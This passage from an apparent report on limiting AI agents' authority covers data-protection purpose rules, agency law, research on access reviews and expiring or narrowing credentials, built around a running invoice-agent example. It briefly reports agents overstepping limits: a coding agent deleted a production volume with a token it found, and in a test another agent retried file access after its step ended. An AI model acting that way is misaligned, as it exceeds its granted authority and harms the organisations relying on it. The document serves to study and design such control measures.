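| Context | Anyone who sends an invoice can expect questions about it | Few people expect a customer to keep a file on their negotiating habits |
| Nature of the data | Mostly names, work addresses and amounts | Ordinary details combined into a profile of a person |
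| Consequences | Later payment, which could hurt a sole trader | Harder bargaining with people marked as soft, and possible trouble with their employers |
| Safeguards | Access limited to the disputed invoice, with a person approving each email | Using codes instead of names would make the ranking useless for negotiations |

The first use is probably compatible, for much the same reason as Digi's testing was, but the ranking probably is not. Even the first use could breach Article 9 if the agent reads widely. A supplier might explain a late delivery by mentioning an employee's operation, and Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless one of its own exceptions applies, however closely the invoices and disputes are linked.

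A finding that the use is compatible applies only to that use of that data. It doesn't show that the agent needs every supplier's correspondence or should be able to edit bank details.

Other rules can apply when a dispute goes to court. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* covers a Swedish civil case about producing an electronic staff register originally compiled for tax control. The CJEU assessed that change of purpose under Article 6(3) and (4), including whether it was necessary and proportionate. The company might therefore have to hand over data it collected for another purpose, but an order for one register would not entitle its agent to search all its files for evidence.

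### What the Spanish and UK regulators say about agents

The AEPD does not regard using an agent as a purpose in itself. It lists new purposes among the problems agents may bring, depending on how an organisation configures them. If adopting an agent means using existing data for another purpose, the AEPD says the controller must tell the people concerned before that use begins. The organisation should also check whether its record of processing activities (the register of what it does with personal data) needs updating, for instance to include new recipients or longer retention periods.

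The guidance is most specific about memory. An agent that remembers earlier work can carry data from one activity into another without anyone copying a file. The AEPD distinguishes information relevant to the whole organisation, to one activity, to one case within that activity, and to one user. It warns that if an organisation doesn't separate the agent's memory by activity, case and user, the agent may use data from unrelated activities or pass that data to outsiders involved in only one activity.

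The same advice covers credentials. If a user supplies a password for one purpose, the agent should not find it in memory when another task requires a login. The AEPD suggests automatically removing credentials that are no longer needed, and requiring a person's approval before the agent uses a remembered one in a critical step. The coding agent that deleted a production volume hosted on Railway had found its token in a file, not in memory, but it made the same error of using a credential because it was available.

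Logs can undo the separation between activities. If several activities share one language model, the model's log may collect the prompts from all of them. The AEPD proposes that the shared component record only where each request came from and its type, while each activity keeps its own detailed log.

For the invoice agent, this would mean keeping separate memories for matching and for disputes, and perhaps one for each dispute. This separation has a drawback, because a record of a supplier's past errors could help settle the next disagreement. The AEPD leaves the degree of separation to the controller, so two companies could follow its guidance and build very different systems. Separate memories also don't limit permissions, so an agent that no longer has January's invoices in memory can read them again if its credential still works.

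The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is more concerned with how organisations describe their purposes. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its work on agentic AI, it warns that organisations may define purposes broadly enough to cover anything an agent might do. It recommends specifying a purpose for each stage of processing. It also says organisations should not give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future", and compares the controls this requires to least privilege. This comes close to making least privilege a regulatory expectation, at least for personal data.

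Some of the people the ICO consulted wanted users to choose an agent's access at the start and extend it as the agent proved reliable. Others preferred broad access from the beginning, because more context helps an agent perform better. Broad initial access is harder to defend under data minimisation, but a company that defines its purpose as giving highly personalised advice can argue that a great deal of data is necessary. How much data an agent may access therefore depends partly on how ambitiously the company defines its purpose.

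The ICO also expects that more capable agents may find new uses for personal data on their own, including data collected for another purpose. It is clear that the organisation remains responsible even if nobody in it chose the new purpose. After *Digi*, blaming the agent would probably be no better a defence than blaming an oversight.

### Changes to the rules in 2026

Parliament has rewritten the UK rules on changed purposes in a new Article 8A of the UK's version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. The article has been in force since 5 February 2026, according to Magrath's *Data Use and Access Act 2025*. It keeps the five factors with small changes and adds a list of new purposes that count as compatible, including purposes to which the person consents, research, and checking that processing complies with the data protection principles. Ministers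 can add to part of the list by regulation, with Parliament's approval.

The UK rule is stricter for data that a controller collected by consent. The controller must usually ask for consent again, unless it could not reasonably be expected to obtain it and one of the listed public-interest grounds applies. The amended Article 5 also states that compatibility alone does not make processing lawful, whereas a recital in the EU text says that a compatible use needs no separate legal basis. A company operating in both places should therefore check the legal basis again even when the new purpose is plainly compatible. The ICO's *What does data protection law say about the compatible reuse* says that organisations must also update the privacy information they give people before processing data for a changed purpose, unless an exemption applies.

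The EU has not yet completed its own reform. The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. Member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data and make it easier to train AI. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose political camps were far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). An article of 17 November on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page still described the GDPR changes as planned.

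### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, ties duties to the purpose of a system rather than of data. Article 3 defines *intended purpose* as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is, roughly, whoever develops the system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses, such as recruiting staff or evaluating their performance.

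Under Article 25, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, or if it makes a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system that remains high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

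Suppose that in October the head of purchasing asks the invoice agent to score her buyers for their annual appraisals. Evaluating workers is on the list of high-risk uses, so the company could become responsible for risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. Because a one-sentence instruction could create all these duties, the company has a strong reason to control who can reassign its agents.

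But the changes the company made, which took the agent from four tools to nine, would not trigger Article 25, because settling ordinary disputes with suppliers, paying them and searching contracts are not on the high-risk list. A provider can also describe its product broadly from the start. An agent sold for general office work can gain many tools without departing from its intended purpose.

Under the 2024 text, most of the duties for high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, so companies should not rely on the original date.

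### How authority lapses in agency law

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others, such as a company's purchasing staff or a person hired to sell a house. It applies whether or not personal data are involved. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, distinguishes what an agent is actually authorised to do from what outsiders may reasonably believe the agent is authorised to do.

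An agent has *actual authority* to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. That authority ends when the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to it. For example, someone hired to sell a house has no authority to sell it again once the sale is complete. If the principal set no end date, the authority lapses after a reasonable time, even if nobody revokes it.

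Unlike authority under agency law, an access token outlasts its task and remains valid until it expires or someone withdraws it. Agency law's default is better, but it depends on the agent noticing that the task has ended. A bookkeeper hired to clear January's backlog can see when the backlog is gone. A software agent might be able to work this out too, but if it didn't, its credential would still be valid, and a thief could use it just as easily as the agent.

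*Apparent authority* protects third parties. It exists when the principal's own conduct leads a third party to reasonably believe that the agent has authority, and it can continue after actual authority ends. Suppose the invoice agent has settled disputes by email since April, and the company has honoured every settlement. In November the company decides that only people may settle disputes, but it doesn't tell the suppliers and leaves the agent's email access in place. A supplier that agrees a settlement with the agent the following week has a good argument that the company is bound. To avoid being bound, the company would need to withdraw the access and tell the suppliers.

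Like that supplier, a service that accepts a token relies on a sign of authority that the company issued and has not withdrawn. But the supplier might become suspicious if the agent offered to pay three times the disputed amount, whereas a service that checks only the token and its scope would accept the payment request.

The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a legal agent. The company may still be bound by what the program does, but it cannot recover its losses from the program as it might from an employee who exceeded their authority. Agency law mostly determines who bears a loss after it has happened, and it gives the company no way to make a payment service refuse the request.

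### Broad purposes, and actions that involve no personal data

Data protection law has the most detailed rules on changed purposes, but many of an agent's most harmful actions have little to do with personal data. The invoice agent could pay a limited company twice, or tell one supplier what another charges. Contract and confidentiality law may provide a remedy, but generally do not require the company to state a purpose for each permission in advance. If an agent deletes a production database, the GDPR may treat the loss of personal data as a security failure, but it would not apply if the database held only machine readings, even though the deletion would be just as damaging.

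Even when personal data are involved, a company may try to avoid the compatibility test by choosing a purpose so broad that nothing counts as a change, such as collecting suppliers' data for "business operations". This is itself a breach, because the purpose is not specified. European authorities also hold that vague wording gives a controller no extra freedom. If the stated purpose is unclear or misleading, they work out the real one from the facts and from what the people concerned could reasonably expect. A controller may group related activities under one overall purpose, but not activities only remotely connected with it.

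This reply works well against a purpose like "business operations" but much less well against "paying suppliers and resolving disputes about their invoices". A supplier would understand the second description, and a regulator would probably accept it. But that description covers all nine tools the invoice agent has by October, since someone resolving a dispute may need to check the contract. It also covers editing a supplier's bank details and then paying that supplier, which is a dangerous combination. The GDPR requires enough detail to protect the people whose data the company uses, but limiting an agent's authority requires a purpose for each task, and sometimes for each step.

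The company could follow the ICO's advice and state separate purposes for matching, disputes and payments. It would then have a basis for giving each activity its own credentials and removing them when the activity ends. The rule against vagueness encourages this but does not clearly require it.

Enforcement is also slow. Digi's test database existed for nearly 18 months, and the regulator learned of it only after Digi reported that a hacker had got in. An agent can misuse a permission in seconds. To stop it in time, the service receiving the agent's request would need the purpose in a form that software can check, which a privacy notice written for people does not provide.

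## How well people review access rights

Few services can check an agent's purpose when a request arrives, so many organisations rely on *access reviews*, also called recertification, in which people periodically check whether each holder of an access right still needs it. Reviewers look for *excessive authorizations*, which are access rights that their holders do not need for their current task. Nearly all the research concerns the access of human staff, and it suggests that reviewers leave most excessive authorizations in place.

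### From inventory to record

A review starts with someone exporting a list of accounts and their rights from every system involved. In October, the invoice agent's nine tools would appear as nine lines in that list, provided the company knows that the agent exists and which credentials it uses.

The organisers then assign each line to a reviewer. This is usually the employee's supervisor but may be the person responsible for the right, such as an application's administrator (Groll, 2025, *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management*). A good decision requires knowing both what the employee does, which the supervisor knows, and what the right permits, which the administrator knows. Often neither person knows both.

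After the reviewer decides whether to keep or remove each right, someone has to carry out the removals. This can take more than deleting an entry, because many rights come from roles or rules. Kern (2026) notes in *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* that correcting an error means adjusting the rule behind it. If the invoice agent gets its payment permission from a role it shares with other software, changing the role affects that software too.

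Finally, the organisation records who decided what. Auditors want this record, and it makes a named person responsible for every right that remains. But when reviewers are careless, they give unneeded rights a recent approval, and Groll warns of a false sense of security.

### How often standards require a review

Companies that handle payment cards follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Service Providers r2* (2025), a self-assessment questionnaire from the PCI Security Standards Council, requires companies to review user accounts and their privileges at least every six months, to confirm that access still fits each person's job function. For application and system accounts, each company sets the review frequency through its own risk analysis. In both cases, the company must address any inappropriate access, and management must acknowledge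 that the remaining access is appropriate. Both rules have been mandatory since 31 March 2025.

If the invoice agent has its own service account, the rule for application accounts presumably applies. If it borrows an employee's account, the six-month rule covers that account, but the reviewer would compare the access with the employee's job instead of the agent's. For application accounts, the reviewer checks whether access remains "appropriate for the function being performed". A function is closer to purpose than a job title is, but the reviewer has to know what the function is.

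PCI DSS also requires companies to revoke a departing user's access immediately and to disable user accounts after 90 days without activity. Similar rules for software would do little to remove the invoice agent's old permission to write to the ledger, because the agent doesn't leave the company as an employee does, and its account is active every day even if it no longer uses that permission.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies select from and many companies copy. It has one control for reviewing accounts and another for reviewing privileges, and lets organisations decide how often to do each. The privilege review is more useful against drift because it checks whether the original reason for a privilege still holds. If an organisation cannot confirm the need, NIST says it should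 take corrective action, so in principle a reviewer who doesn't know why an agent has a permission should not simply leave it in place.

SP 800-53 already covers service accounts and processes acting on behalf of users, which is broad enough to include agents. NIST is developing more specific guidance in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project to adapt the catalogue to AI. (A September 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) NIST plans one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents, but by 20 October it had posted an outline only for predictive systems.

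When a standard doesn't specify how often to review access rights, ISACA's *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, an article from the professional association for IT auditors, suggests basing the frequency on risk. For example, high-risk rights to carry out transactions could be reviewed quarterly. The invoice agent's payment permission would be one of these rights.

### Why reviewers struggle

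Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed practitioners and found five difficulties: scale, technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how these affect reviews. Rights often have obscure names, so reviewers guess, and they tend to keep access. Managers don't see reviews as their real work but have to do them repeatedly. Most organisations need only one review a year, but some run them quarterly in case too few managers take part in any one round. Exceptions include an employee covering for a colleague on leave or needing brief access for a training course.

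Jaferian and colleagues concluded from their interviews that a reviewer needs to know about the users, their jobs, their access rights and the history of the access policy. They designed an interface, AuthzMap, around these needs and compared it with two commercial systems, using 340 participants and seven review scenarios. AuthzMap made participants more efficient in five of the seven scenarios, but it improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another.

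### A quarterly review of 71,464 rights

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to tell whether reviewers decided correctly, because nobody has a list of the right answers. In *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling*, Groll, Kern and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to judge the decisions afterwards. They used data from a European company that has more than 15,000 employees and must hold regular reviews under regulations.

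One study examined a quarterly review in which 855 reviewers faced 71,464 decisions, an average of 84 each. The decisions covered 10,891 employees and 1,623 permissions in 13 application systems. The reviewers kept 67,116 rights and revoked 887, or 1.2 per cent of the total. They made no decision on another 3,461, almost four times as many as they revoked.

The low figure alone doesn't prove that the reviewers were careless, because this company reviews access every quarter and earlier rounds may already have removed the obviously excessive permissions. To judge individual decisions, Groll and colleagues adapted a technique for checking the work of people who label data for machine learning. For each reviewer, they trained a small model to predict that person's decisions from attributes of the employee and the permission. They then compared each decision with what the other reviewers' models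 predicted for the same case.

The first version was useless because the models voted to keep nearly everything. Most of the decisions they had learned from were approvals, and many models were voting on departments and applications their reviewers had never dealt with. The team therefore weighted each vote by experience, meaning how many attributes the decision shared with those the reviewer had actually made. Let $B$ be the other reviewers' models, $K$ the ones among them that would keep the right, and $e_b$ the experience of model $b$. The score for a decision is

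$$q = \frac{\sum_{b \in K} e_b}{\sum_{b \in B} e_b}.$$

The algorithm flags an approval as doubtful if $q$ falls below a threshold, which was 0.6 in the final test. Suppose three models have experience values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and only the first would remove the right. Two of the three would keep it, but $q$ is (0.5 + 0.1)/1.5 = 0.4, so the algorithm flags the approval.

The final test covered one large application, where reviewers had approved 34,744 rights. The algorithm flagged 33 approvals, and experts working with the researchers confirmed that 30 were wrong. In one case, a manager had marked two employees' rights for removal because both had left the company in the past month. A system administrator responsible for four of their other rights had not heard about this and approved those rights. Other errors apparently came from haste or from pressing the wrong button.

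Thirty out of 33 is a good hit rate, but it doesn't measure how many bad approvals the algorithm missed. The team chose a strict threshold so that the experts would have only a few cases to check. The models also learn from the decisions of the reviewers they are meant to check, so if nearly every manager keeps the same unnecessary right, the models will recommend keeping it too.

### How much excess one review removes

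Baumer and colleagues asked ten access management specialists what proportion of access rights is excessive in medium-sized and large organisations. All ten worked in Germany and had at least five years' experience. Their estimates averaged 22.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points.

Suppose a company has 10,000 rights, of which 2,280 are excessive. Its reviewers revoke 120 of them, or 1.2 per cent of all rights, and make no mistakes. That leaves 2,160 excessive rights among 9,880, and

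$$\frac{2{,}160}{9{,}880} \approx 21.9\%.$$

A perfectly accurate review would therefore lower the excess by less than one percentage point. At that pace, removing all of it would take 19 quarterly reviews, or nearly five years, even if nobody granted another unneeded right.

However, the two rates come from different sources. The 22.8 per cent is the average of ten professionals' estimates for organisations in general, and the 1.2 per cent comes from one company, where nobody measured how many rights were actually excessive. If only 3 per cent of that company's rights were excessive, its reviewers may have found a substantial share of them. The calculation shows how little a review achieves if both rates hold in the same organisation, which is plausible but unproven.

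### An experiment with preselected answers

Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment with known right answers. They gave 102 students, mostly from business informatics and IT security, a one-page description of a fictional marketing department with three teams. Each student then judged 160 existing rights, of which 80 were necessary and 80 excessive. They randomly assigned the students to three groups of 34. One group saw no preselected answer, one saw "accept" preselected for every right, and one saw "reject" preselected for every right. Students could change any answer.

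The study's main measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of two percentages. One is the share of necessary rights that staff hold, and the other is the share of unnecessary rights that they do not hold. The second percentage includes 232 unnecessary rights that nobody in the fictional department held and no student saw. Before the review, balanced accuracy was therefore already

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{80}{80}+\frac{232}{312}\right) \approx 87.2\%,$$

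and a student who changed nothing would have scored 87.2 per cent.

| Average result | No default | Default accept | Default reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights revoked, out of 160 | 67.5 | 66.1 | 77.2 |
| Excessive rights revoked, out of 80 | 60 | 59 | 64 |
| Necessary rights revoked, out of 80 | 8 | 7 | 13 |
| Balanced accuracy | 91.9% | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| Excessive share of the rights kept | 21.0% | 20.8% | 22.9% |
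| Minutes taken | 26 | 19 | 21 |

Baumer and colleagues do not report the second and third rows, but both follow from the averages they published. If a student wrongly keeps $f$ excessive rights and wrongly revokes $m$ necessary ones, the number of revocations is $80 - f + m$ and balanced accuracy is $1 - m/160 - f/624$. Solving these equations with each group's average revocations and balanced accuracy gives its average $f$ and $m$.

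The default-reject group revoked about ten more rights than the group with no default, but roughly half of the extra revocations removed access that people needed. The gains and losses cancelled out, and the average student in every group judged 131 or 132 of the 160 rights correctly. Balanced accuracy fell because a wrongly revoked right lowers it almost four times as much as a wrongly kept one (1/160 against 1/624).

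Baumer and colleagues write that the default-reject group revoked fewer excessive rights than the group with no default. They seem to infer this from the percentage of kept rights that were excessive, calculated for each student and then averaged. A student who kept only 20 rights, half of them excessive, counts as much in that average as one who kept 100. By count, the default-reject group revoked more excessive rights than the no-default group, 64 against 60. One student in the default-reject group rejected all 160 rights, and without that student the group would have averaged about 75 revocations.

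The difference in revocations between the groups was statistically significant ($p$ = 0.039), but the differences in accuracy were not. With 34 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Whether default rejection is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Baumer and colleagues think some wrong revocations are tolerable, because a wrong approval makes excessive access look legitimate. This is a good argument when the permission is to issue payments, but it is weaker when the permission is only to read the staff calendar.

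Defaults cut review time by 16 to 24 per cent without a significant loss of accuracy. Across all students, time spent did not correlate significantly with accuracy. But the six students who finished within six minutes averaged 77.1 per cent balanced accuracy, which is worse than leaving every right unchanged.

Even with no default, students kept 58 per cent of the rights when only half were necessary. The students had no coworkers to upset, so Baumer and colleagues suggest that people generally prefer to leave things as they are. The pressure to approve is stronger at work, where people quickly notice a wrong revocation and blame the reviewer, while a wrong approval stays hidden and everyone who approved the right earlier shares the responsibility.

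The students' error rates also suggest a better reason for managers to hold back from revoking rights. Without a default, students removed about 75 per cent of the excessive rights and 10 per cent of the necessary ones. At those rates, managers at the company with 10,000 rights would remove about 1,700 excessive rights and 750 necessary ones. Necessary rights are much more common there, so nearly a third of all revocations would interrupt someone's work. After one such round, a manager may well approve everything in the next.

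How students review a fictional department is only a rough guide to how managers review their own staff. The evidence is also narrow. Kern knew of no work outside his own dissertation on whether review decisions are correct, and that dissertation includes both the 2021 study and the experiment, so both come from the same circle of researchers. Baumer and Kern also worked for Nexis, the company whose review software the students used.

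### What carries over to agents

The students had a page explaining what each team did and still got more than one in six decisions wrong. The invoice agent's reviewer may have no such page, and the name "finance-agent" does not show the agent's current job. Of the information Jaferian and colleagues think a reviewer needs, the list of rights is probably easy to obtain, but the job and the history behind it may be known only to a manager who has left.

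A company could require reviewers to write down the purpose of each right they keep. One of the experts Baumer and colleagues interviewed had tried something similar with human staff, requiring a note on every right. One reviewer entered question marks in every field to get past the check.

Agents also change faster than companies review their access. If changes happen at random times, each waits on average half the interval between reviews, which is three months under a six-month rule. Suppose the company reviews access on 1 January and 1 July, and the invoice agent gains its payment tool on 10 July. Nobody examines that permission until January, by which time the agent has another tool and a new owner. A helper agent that someone creates in February and shuts down in May is never reviewed. Microsoft (2026), which sells identity software, acknowledges that this pace challenges even mature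 security programmes. Many organisations have not yet done a first review. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the software company Syskit found only 43 per cent of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review.

A list with one line per right also hides dangerous combinations, such as being able to both edit supplier records and issue payments. Groll describes a partial remedy in separation-of-duties rules, which forbid anyone from holding certain rights together. Software can enforce these rules between reviews, but someone has to identify the dangerous combinations first.

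Agents' access should be easier to review than staff access in one respect, because revoking an agent's permission offends nobody and the company can restore it within minutes if the work stops. For low-risk tasks, the company could remove a doubtful permission for a week and see what fails. That would make default rejection more attractive for agents than for staff, though a week is too short to reveal a permission that the agent needs only once a year.

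### Reviews triggered by a change

A company can also review an agent whenever something important about it changes. SP 800-53 provides for this with human users by requiring organisations to notify account managers when an account is no longer needed, when someone leaves or transfers, and when a person's use of the system or need for information changes. Another of its controls fits the case of an agent gaining a tool quite closely, since it requires applications to declare at installation what access they need and organisations to approve later changes.

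For staff, Raguseo (2019), writing for IBM, recommended a complete review once a year and quarterly reviews of whatever had changed since the last quarter. For the invoice agent, reviewing only the changes would take five decisions between April and October, whereas re-examining every right at each of the three changes would take 7 + 8 + 9 = 24. But those five decisions are the same ones that allowed the agent's authority to grow. Making 24 decisions over six months is little work when the agent can issue payments.

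A list of changed permissions also misses several of the events that ought to trigger a review.

| Event | Example with the invoice agent | Does a list of changed permissions show it? |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | Payments in July | Yes, unless the tool's operator has changed an existing tool |
| New task | Supplier disputes in April | Only if the task comes with new permissions |
| New owner | The head of purchasing in October | No |
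| New model | The company replaces the agent's language model with a more capable one | No |
| End of a task | Another system takes over invoice matching | No |

A new model belongs on the list because it may be able to do more with the same nine permissions if it is better at combining them. The end of a task matters most for drift and is the hardest event to detect, because often nobody announces that the work is over. An organisation could detect it only by keeping an up-to-date record of each agent's current tasks.

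Reviews triggered by a change depend on someone reporting it, and staff who reassign an agent with one sentence may not think of that as a change to report. Scheduled reviews can catch changes that nobody reported. It is sensible to use both, with a full review of the agent's permissions at each known change and a periodic one as a backstop. More reviews also give managers more chances to rush, so companies will probably have to reserve this combination for agents that can move money, delete data or send information outside the company.

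### Software as a reviewer

If people lack the time and knowledge to review agents well, software could do some of the work. Nair (2026), in *MS Entra Dynamic Permissions For Detecting Excessive AI Agent Access*, describes a Microsoft feature intended to find agents with excessive access and give them permissions based on their tasks. The description does not show how well the feature works, which would require measuring how many excessive permissions it finds and how many necessary ones it flags by mistake.

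The algorithm from the 2021 study at least has a measured hit rate, but it would work poorly for agents because it relies on many reviewers having judged similar employees with similar rights. A company may have only one invoice agent, and comparing it with other companies' agents would not show this agent's current purpose.

Software could instead advise a human reviewer. To estimate the most such advice could help, Baumer and colleagues grouped together the student decisions in which the preselected answer happened to be correct, as if a perfect adviser had chosen it. Balanced accuracy in these cases was 93.1 per cent, and 17.8 per cent of the rights the students kept were still excessive. Where the preselected answer was wrong, the figures were 88.5 and 23.8 per cent. The students had no reason to trust a default that was the same on every line, so they might follow a real adviser more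 closely, including when it was wrong.

Both kinds of software leave the burden on whoever wants to remove access. An expiry date reverses this, because the agent loses the permission unless someone renews it.

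## Credentials that expire, narrow and can be withdrawn

An expiry date ends access only if a person or a system can refuse to renew it. Under OAuth, the most widely deployed standard for access tokens, software can renew an agent's access for months without checking whether the task still exists.

### What an OAuth token contains

OAuth lets an application act in someone's account at another service without learning that person's password. MCP, the standard that connects agents to tools, requires a version of OAuth, as Ibrahim and Li note in *Overlaying Governance* (2026). Suppose the invoice agent needs to read supplier correspondence. An accounts manager logs in to an *authorization server* and approves a list of scopes. The server then issues an *access token*, which the agent sends to the mail service with every request. The mail service checks that the token is genuine and unexpired,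 and that its scope covers the request.

Access tokens usually last minutes or hours. So that the manager doesn't have to log in each time one expires, the authorization server can also give the agent a *refresh token*, a longer-lived credential that the agent exchanges for new access tokens. The agent sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, so fewer systems can leak it.

*Token exchange* lets an agent delegate by sending its token to the authorization server and receiving a new one for a helper. The new token can have an "act" field that names the helper and, nested inside it, the earlier agents in the chain. A "may_act" field can restrict who may act for whom. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that recording a chain of delegation does not narrow the authority passed along it. Token exchange also doesn't restrict which permitted operations an agent may combine,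 or take account of what the agent has already done.

A token for the April work might contain the names of the agent, the manager and the mail service, the scope "mail.read" and an expiry time 15 minutes away. OAuth has no standard field for the task (a dispute over one invoice), the purpose (settling it) or completion (the settlement, after which the agent should stop reading). A company can add its own fields for the task and purpose if its services agree on how to check them. Completion is harder to record because the server fixes the token's contents before the dispute ends, so some system has to find out later whether the task is over.

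### A 15-minute token that lasts 90 days

Suppose each access token lasts 15 minutes and the agent can keep renewing it for 90 days. The agent will go through

$$4 \times 24 \times 90 = 8{,}640$$

tokens. At each renewal, the server checks that the refresh token is valid and comes from the right agent. If the dispute ends after three days, the server issues 8,352 of those tokens during the 87 days when the agent no longer has a reason to read the correspondence.

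The short lifetime still limits the damage from theft. Someone who steals only the access token can use it for at most 15 minutes, whereas many of the tokens taken in the Salesloft breach were months old. A draft by Kumar (2026) on OAuth grants for agents also requires refresh-token rotation, in which the server replaces the refresh token at each use. An attempt to reuse an old token suggests that somebody has copied it. But rotation doesn't stop the rightful agent from renewing its access after its task has ended.

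Fifteen minutes is also a long time for software. The agent that deleted a production volume at Railway did it in nine seconds. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an OpenID Foundation paper, therefore suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows. A credential that permits one payment limits the damage even if nobody withdraws it in time, though that payment could still go to the wrong account.

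### Renewal that depends on an event

In *Intent-Aware Authorization for Zero Trust CI/CD*, Avirneni (2025) makes each renewal depend on a current justification. The design is for software deployment, where automated jobs release new code. A broker, a service that issues credentials on request, checks the job's identity, whether an approved change ticket is in force, and whether the time falls within a permitted window. If all three checks pass, the job gets a token that lasts 5 to 15 minutes. If someone withdraws the approval or the window closes, the broker refuses the next token but does not cancel the current one, so access can outlast its justification by up to 15 minutes.

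With such a broker, the invoice agent would lose access within 15 minutes of the dispute ending, instead of keeping it for another 87 days. This works only if someone closes the ticket. A forgotten ticket leaves access in place just as a forgotten permission does, although staff have more reason to close tickets, if only to clear their work queues. An open ticket also doesn't show that each use of the access is related to the dispute. The agent could read another supplier's emails unless its scope prevented that.

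Avirneni provides example policies and code but no measurements. The design also makes every job depend on the ticket system. Avirneni recommends refusing access by default when that system is down, so an outage could stop all releases.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the same idea to steps within a single coding task. In one example, an agent adding a timeout setting needs to edit a second file. A monitor called PORTICO gives it temporary handles for that file and cancels them when the relevant tests pass. PORTICO runs the tests itself and ignores any claim by the agent that it has finished. If the agent could decide when its subtask was finished, it could keep its access indefinitely.

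To isolate the effect of cancelling access, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. In ten runs, the agent tried to read the file again after the step had ended. PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. This result follows almost directly from the design. It confirms that the mechanism works, but it doesn't show that leftover access often causes harm.

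A company could also revoke an agent's credentials in response to other events. Surapani and colleagues' list includes task completion, a cancelled workflow, the removal of a tool and a change of prompt or model. They also distinguish suspended agents from retired ones, which would let a company pause an agent when its ticket lapses and resume it later. Microsoft recommends keeping an agent's identity stable but granting extra privileges only while a workflow runs. In guidance from July 2026, it warns that temporary access with no expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

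### Credentials that any holder can narrow

*AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, notes that in OAuth only the authorization server can narrow a token's scope. An agent must therefore contact the server before giving a helper a token with narrower scope. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a credential that removes this step. Any holder of a macaroon can add a restriction, called a *caveat*, without contacting anyone, and later recipients cannot remove it.

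Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code that nobody can feasibly compute without the key. The service that issues the macaroon has a secret key $K$ and gives the macaroon an identifier $id$. The first signature is

$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, id).$$

To add the caveat $c_i$, a holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

$$s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i).$$

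The macaroon contains the identifier, all the caveats and only the latest signature. Suppose the invoice agent adds the caveat "only emails about this invoice" and passes the new macaroon to a helper. To remove that caveat, the helper would need the previous signature, which it never received and cannot work out from the new one. When the helper makes a request, the service uses $K$ to recompute the chain of signatures. It accepts the macaroon only if the last signature it computes matches the one in the macaroon and every caveat holds.

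Every caveat in a macaroon must hold, so a later caveat cannot relax an earlier one. If one caveat sets expiry at 18:00 and the next at 20:00, the macaroon expires at 18:00. Madden (2024) describes how OAuth systems can use macaroons, with scopes and expiry times as caveats.

A macaroon can also require proof from another service. For example, the company could add a caveat requiring recent proof from its ticket system that the dispute is open. The mail service would then refuse the agent once the dispute had closed and the last proof had expired. This ties the credential to the task's status, but the agent must keep fetching new proofs while it works.

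Macaroons have drawbacks. The key that lets a service verify a macaroon also lets it create one, so they work best where the services trust each other. *AIP* considers the caveats too simple for rules about budgets or a tool's parameters. A macaroon typically has one expiry time for the whole credential, whereas *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a separate one for each permission. Madden adds that macaroons have no formal standard. The agent also still holds its own broader macaroon, and nothing prevents it from giving the helper that one instead of a narrower one.

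### One grant from user to agent to helper

Muruaga avoids relying on the agent by having infrastructure outside it calculate each narrowing. A scope has four parts: the permitted resources $R$, actions $A$ and classes of data $D$, and a list $X$ of pairs of actions that must not occur together. At each hand-over, the infrastructure combines the giver's scope with a scope set for the recipient's role:

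$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{giver}} \cap R_{\text{role}}, \qquad X_{\text{new}} = X_{\text{giver}} \cup X_{\text{role}}.$$

Actions and classes of data follow the same rule as resources, so the recipient gets only what both scopes permit. It is also subject to every ban in either of them. For a dispute over one invoice, with an expiry time added, the chain might look like this:

| | Accounts manager | Invoice agent | Helper agent |
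|---|---|---|---|
| Data | All suppliers' invoices and emails | One supplier's invoices and emails | Emails about one invoice |
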